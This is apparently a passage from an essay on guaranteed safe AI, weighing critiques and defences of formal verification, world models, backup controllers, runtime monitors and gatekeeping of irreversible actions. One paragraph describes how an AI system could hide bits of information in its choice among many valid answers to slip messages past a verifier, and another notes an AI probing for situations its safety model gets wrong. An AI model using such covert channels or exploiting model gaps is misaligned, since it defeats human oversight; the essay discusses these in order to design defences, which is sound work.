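Private investors are also funding software verification. &Truth, which is building on Lean to check code in many languages, raised $70 million (Kim (2026), *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). One of its founders is Clark Barrett, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (Bipsiq (2026), *&Truth Raises $70 Million in Seed Funding to Develop Software Verification Technology*). Sequent, a smaller company backed by Jaan Tallinn's Metaplanet, raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules (Dina (2026), *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

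ARIA attributes its change of plan to the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that the physical projects had failed. But the change leaves largely untested the most ambitious part of the proposal, which was to have an advanced AI system control physical equipment under a proof of safety.

### Objections about models and harm

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to mathematical models and can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified the lander's software, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so eliminating every software failure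 would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone, we would have to simulate the virus and the whole body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need accurate starting data. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1,400 terabytes, so mapping the whole brain in the same detail would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

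Harm also has no agreed formal definition. For example, it isn't clear how a specification should treat a genuine photograph that misleads people because it is shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases of harm, and warn that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. A specification could instead forbid an AI system from giving advice it believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to find out what the system believes. Safety would also depend on the system's estimate of the consequences, which might be wrong.

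Even with a good model and specification, the proof might not apply to the machine in use. A buyer can't easily confirm that every circuit in a DNA synthesiser matches the design in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see which system is answering. Dickson therefore expects such guarantees to require continuous physical inspections. Ammann's thesis lists this possible mismatch as an open problem. The problem doesn't arise for a Lean proof of a theorem, because the file that the kernel checks is the proof itself.

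Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but doubted it would help enough with modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived. AI has since become very good at proving, as the 180 million lines for open-source libraries show. But those proofs are about code, so they don't resolve the doubts about modelling people or viruses.

### Replies: cautious models and limited guarantees

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a model can be useful without being exact. If a reactor is safe below 80 degrees, it is enough for the model to show that the temperature will stay below 50. Ammann calls this kind of model a *sound overapproximation*, because it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. The disadvantage is that the verifier may reject safe actions.

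For viruses, Ammann suggests testing whether any viral protein could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, so there is no need for an enormous simulation of the body. The test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and it is sound only if the model includes every way a virus can get into a cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that biology is nowhere near ready for such methods, because we don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA.

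In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro gives a simpler answer in which a board of experts could approve a list of safe DNA sequences and the synthesiser would refuse to make anything else. Checking a sequence against a list is easy for a computer and requires no model of the body. But the board can make mistakes, scientists would have to wait for approval of new sequences, and the machine would still need protection against tampering.

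Dickson describes the aim as a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objects that the 2024 paper allows specifications that limit the probability of harm instead. The paper also includes a simple calculation for an imperfect model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

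With ε at 0.1%, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The proof assumes a value for ε but can't establish it, because that takes evidence about the world. The assumed value may be too low if an attacker, or the AI system itself, looks for situations the model gets wrong.

Shorter guarantees are therefore easier to defend. Ammann describes letting an advanced AI system stay in control only while a simpler backup could still bring everything to safety. For example, a cart starts 11 metres from a wall and moves 3 metres per step, and the backup needs 4 metres to stop it. After two steps the cart is 5 metres from the wall, so the backup can still stop it. A third step would leave only 2 metres, so the backup takes over and brakes before that step. Nobody needs to understand how the advanced system makes its decisions. But if the floor is wet and stopping takes 6 metres, the cart will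 hit the wall, even though the proof was valid for a dry floor.

A *runtime monitor* can reduce this risk by comparing what happens with what the model predicted and switching to the backup if they differ. I think a monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can reveal that it isn't, though perhaps not in time. One commenter on Ammann's post thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

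The same commenter, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, made the stronger point that supporters argue for feasibility and urgency using different kinds of systems. Their examples of feasible guarantees come from well-understood settings that exclude ordinary language, but the general AI systems they cite to show urgency don't operate in such settings. Ammann's post accepts much of this limit on scope, recommending the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. It also argues that securing critical infrastructure would be valuable even if the approach were never extended beyond it.

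A verified answer could also contain a hidden message. If a task has 1,024 acceptable answers, an AI system can convey ten bits of information by choosing one of them. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique, so that the system can only give it or decline. For example, 8,051 has just one pair of factors greater than 1, so a system asked to factor it has no choice of answer. Most programs and proofs can take many forms, and Lean's kernel doesn't check why a proposer chose a particular one.

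### Experiments as checkers

In laboratory science, the check is usually an experiment, which can be slow, expensive and wrong. When good candidates are rare, most of those that pass a fallible check can be bad. Repeating the check removes more of the bad candidates but also loses more of the good ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate drugs work, and a test passes 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. Only 14% of the drugs that pass once work, compared with 72% of those that pass twice and about 98% of those that pass three times, but only 51 of the 100 working drugs pass all three tests.

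Repeated tests, like repeated reviews of a proof, help less if they share errors. A contaminated sample will probably give the same false result each time. Experiments can also have specification gaps; for example, bleach would pass a test that measured only whether a substance kills cancer cells in a dish.

Slow checks make self-assessment more important. One of h1's successful Lean proofs took 1,123 rounds of work, which would have lasted more than 21 years if each round had required a week-long experiment. An AI system that proposes experiments therefore needs to estimate well which ones are worth doing, whereas one that works with Lean can make many bad guesses and still succeed.

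Safety tests are experiments too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. That conclusion is slightly generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Even then, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, the result might not last if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

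Guaranteed safe AI needs experiments, because only observations can show whether a world model is accurate. For complex subjects such as climate and epidemics, Ammann's thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of a climate model don't contradict one another, but not that its forecasts are right. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that improve their world models while interacting with their surroundings, which means they would have to take some actions before their models were accurate.

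### Actions that nobody can check first

Wrong Lean proofs have no effect outside the computer, so a proposer can submit thousands and use the error messages to improve. An action in the world can do damage before anyone sees the result. An AI system can't take back a secret it has sent to a stranger, and releasing an organism to find out whether it is dangerous could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. A gatekeeper can approve or reject such an action in advance, but it has to rely on a prediction of the effects.

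Rejecting an output is always safe in proof checking, but it isn't always safe when an AI system controls a machine. A gatekeeper that blocks every command to a moving car leaves the car uncontrolled. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

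A backup helps only if there is still a safe state to return to. For irreversible actions, people can restrict the system to a list of approved actions, as in Omohundro's DNA proposal, or have it prepare an action for someone else to carry out. An assistant might draft an email for a person to send. That person can check the wording but still has to guess how the recipient will react.
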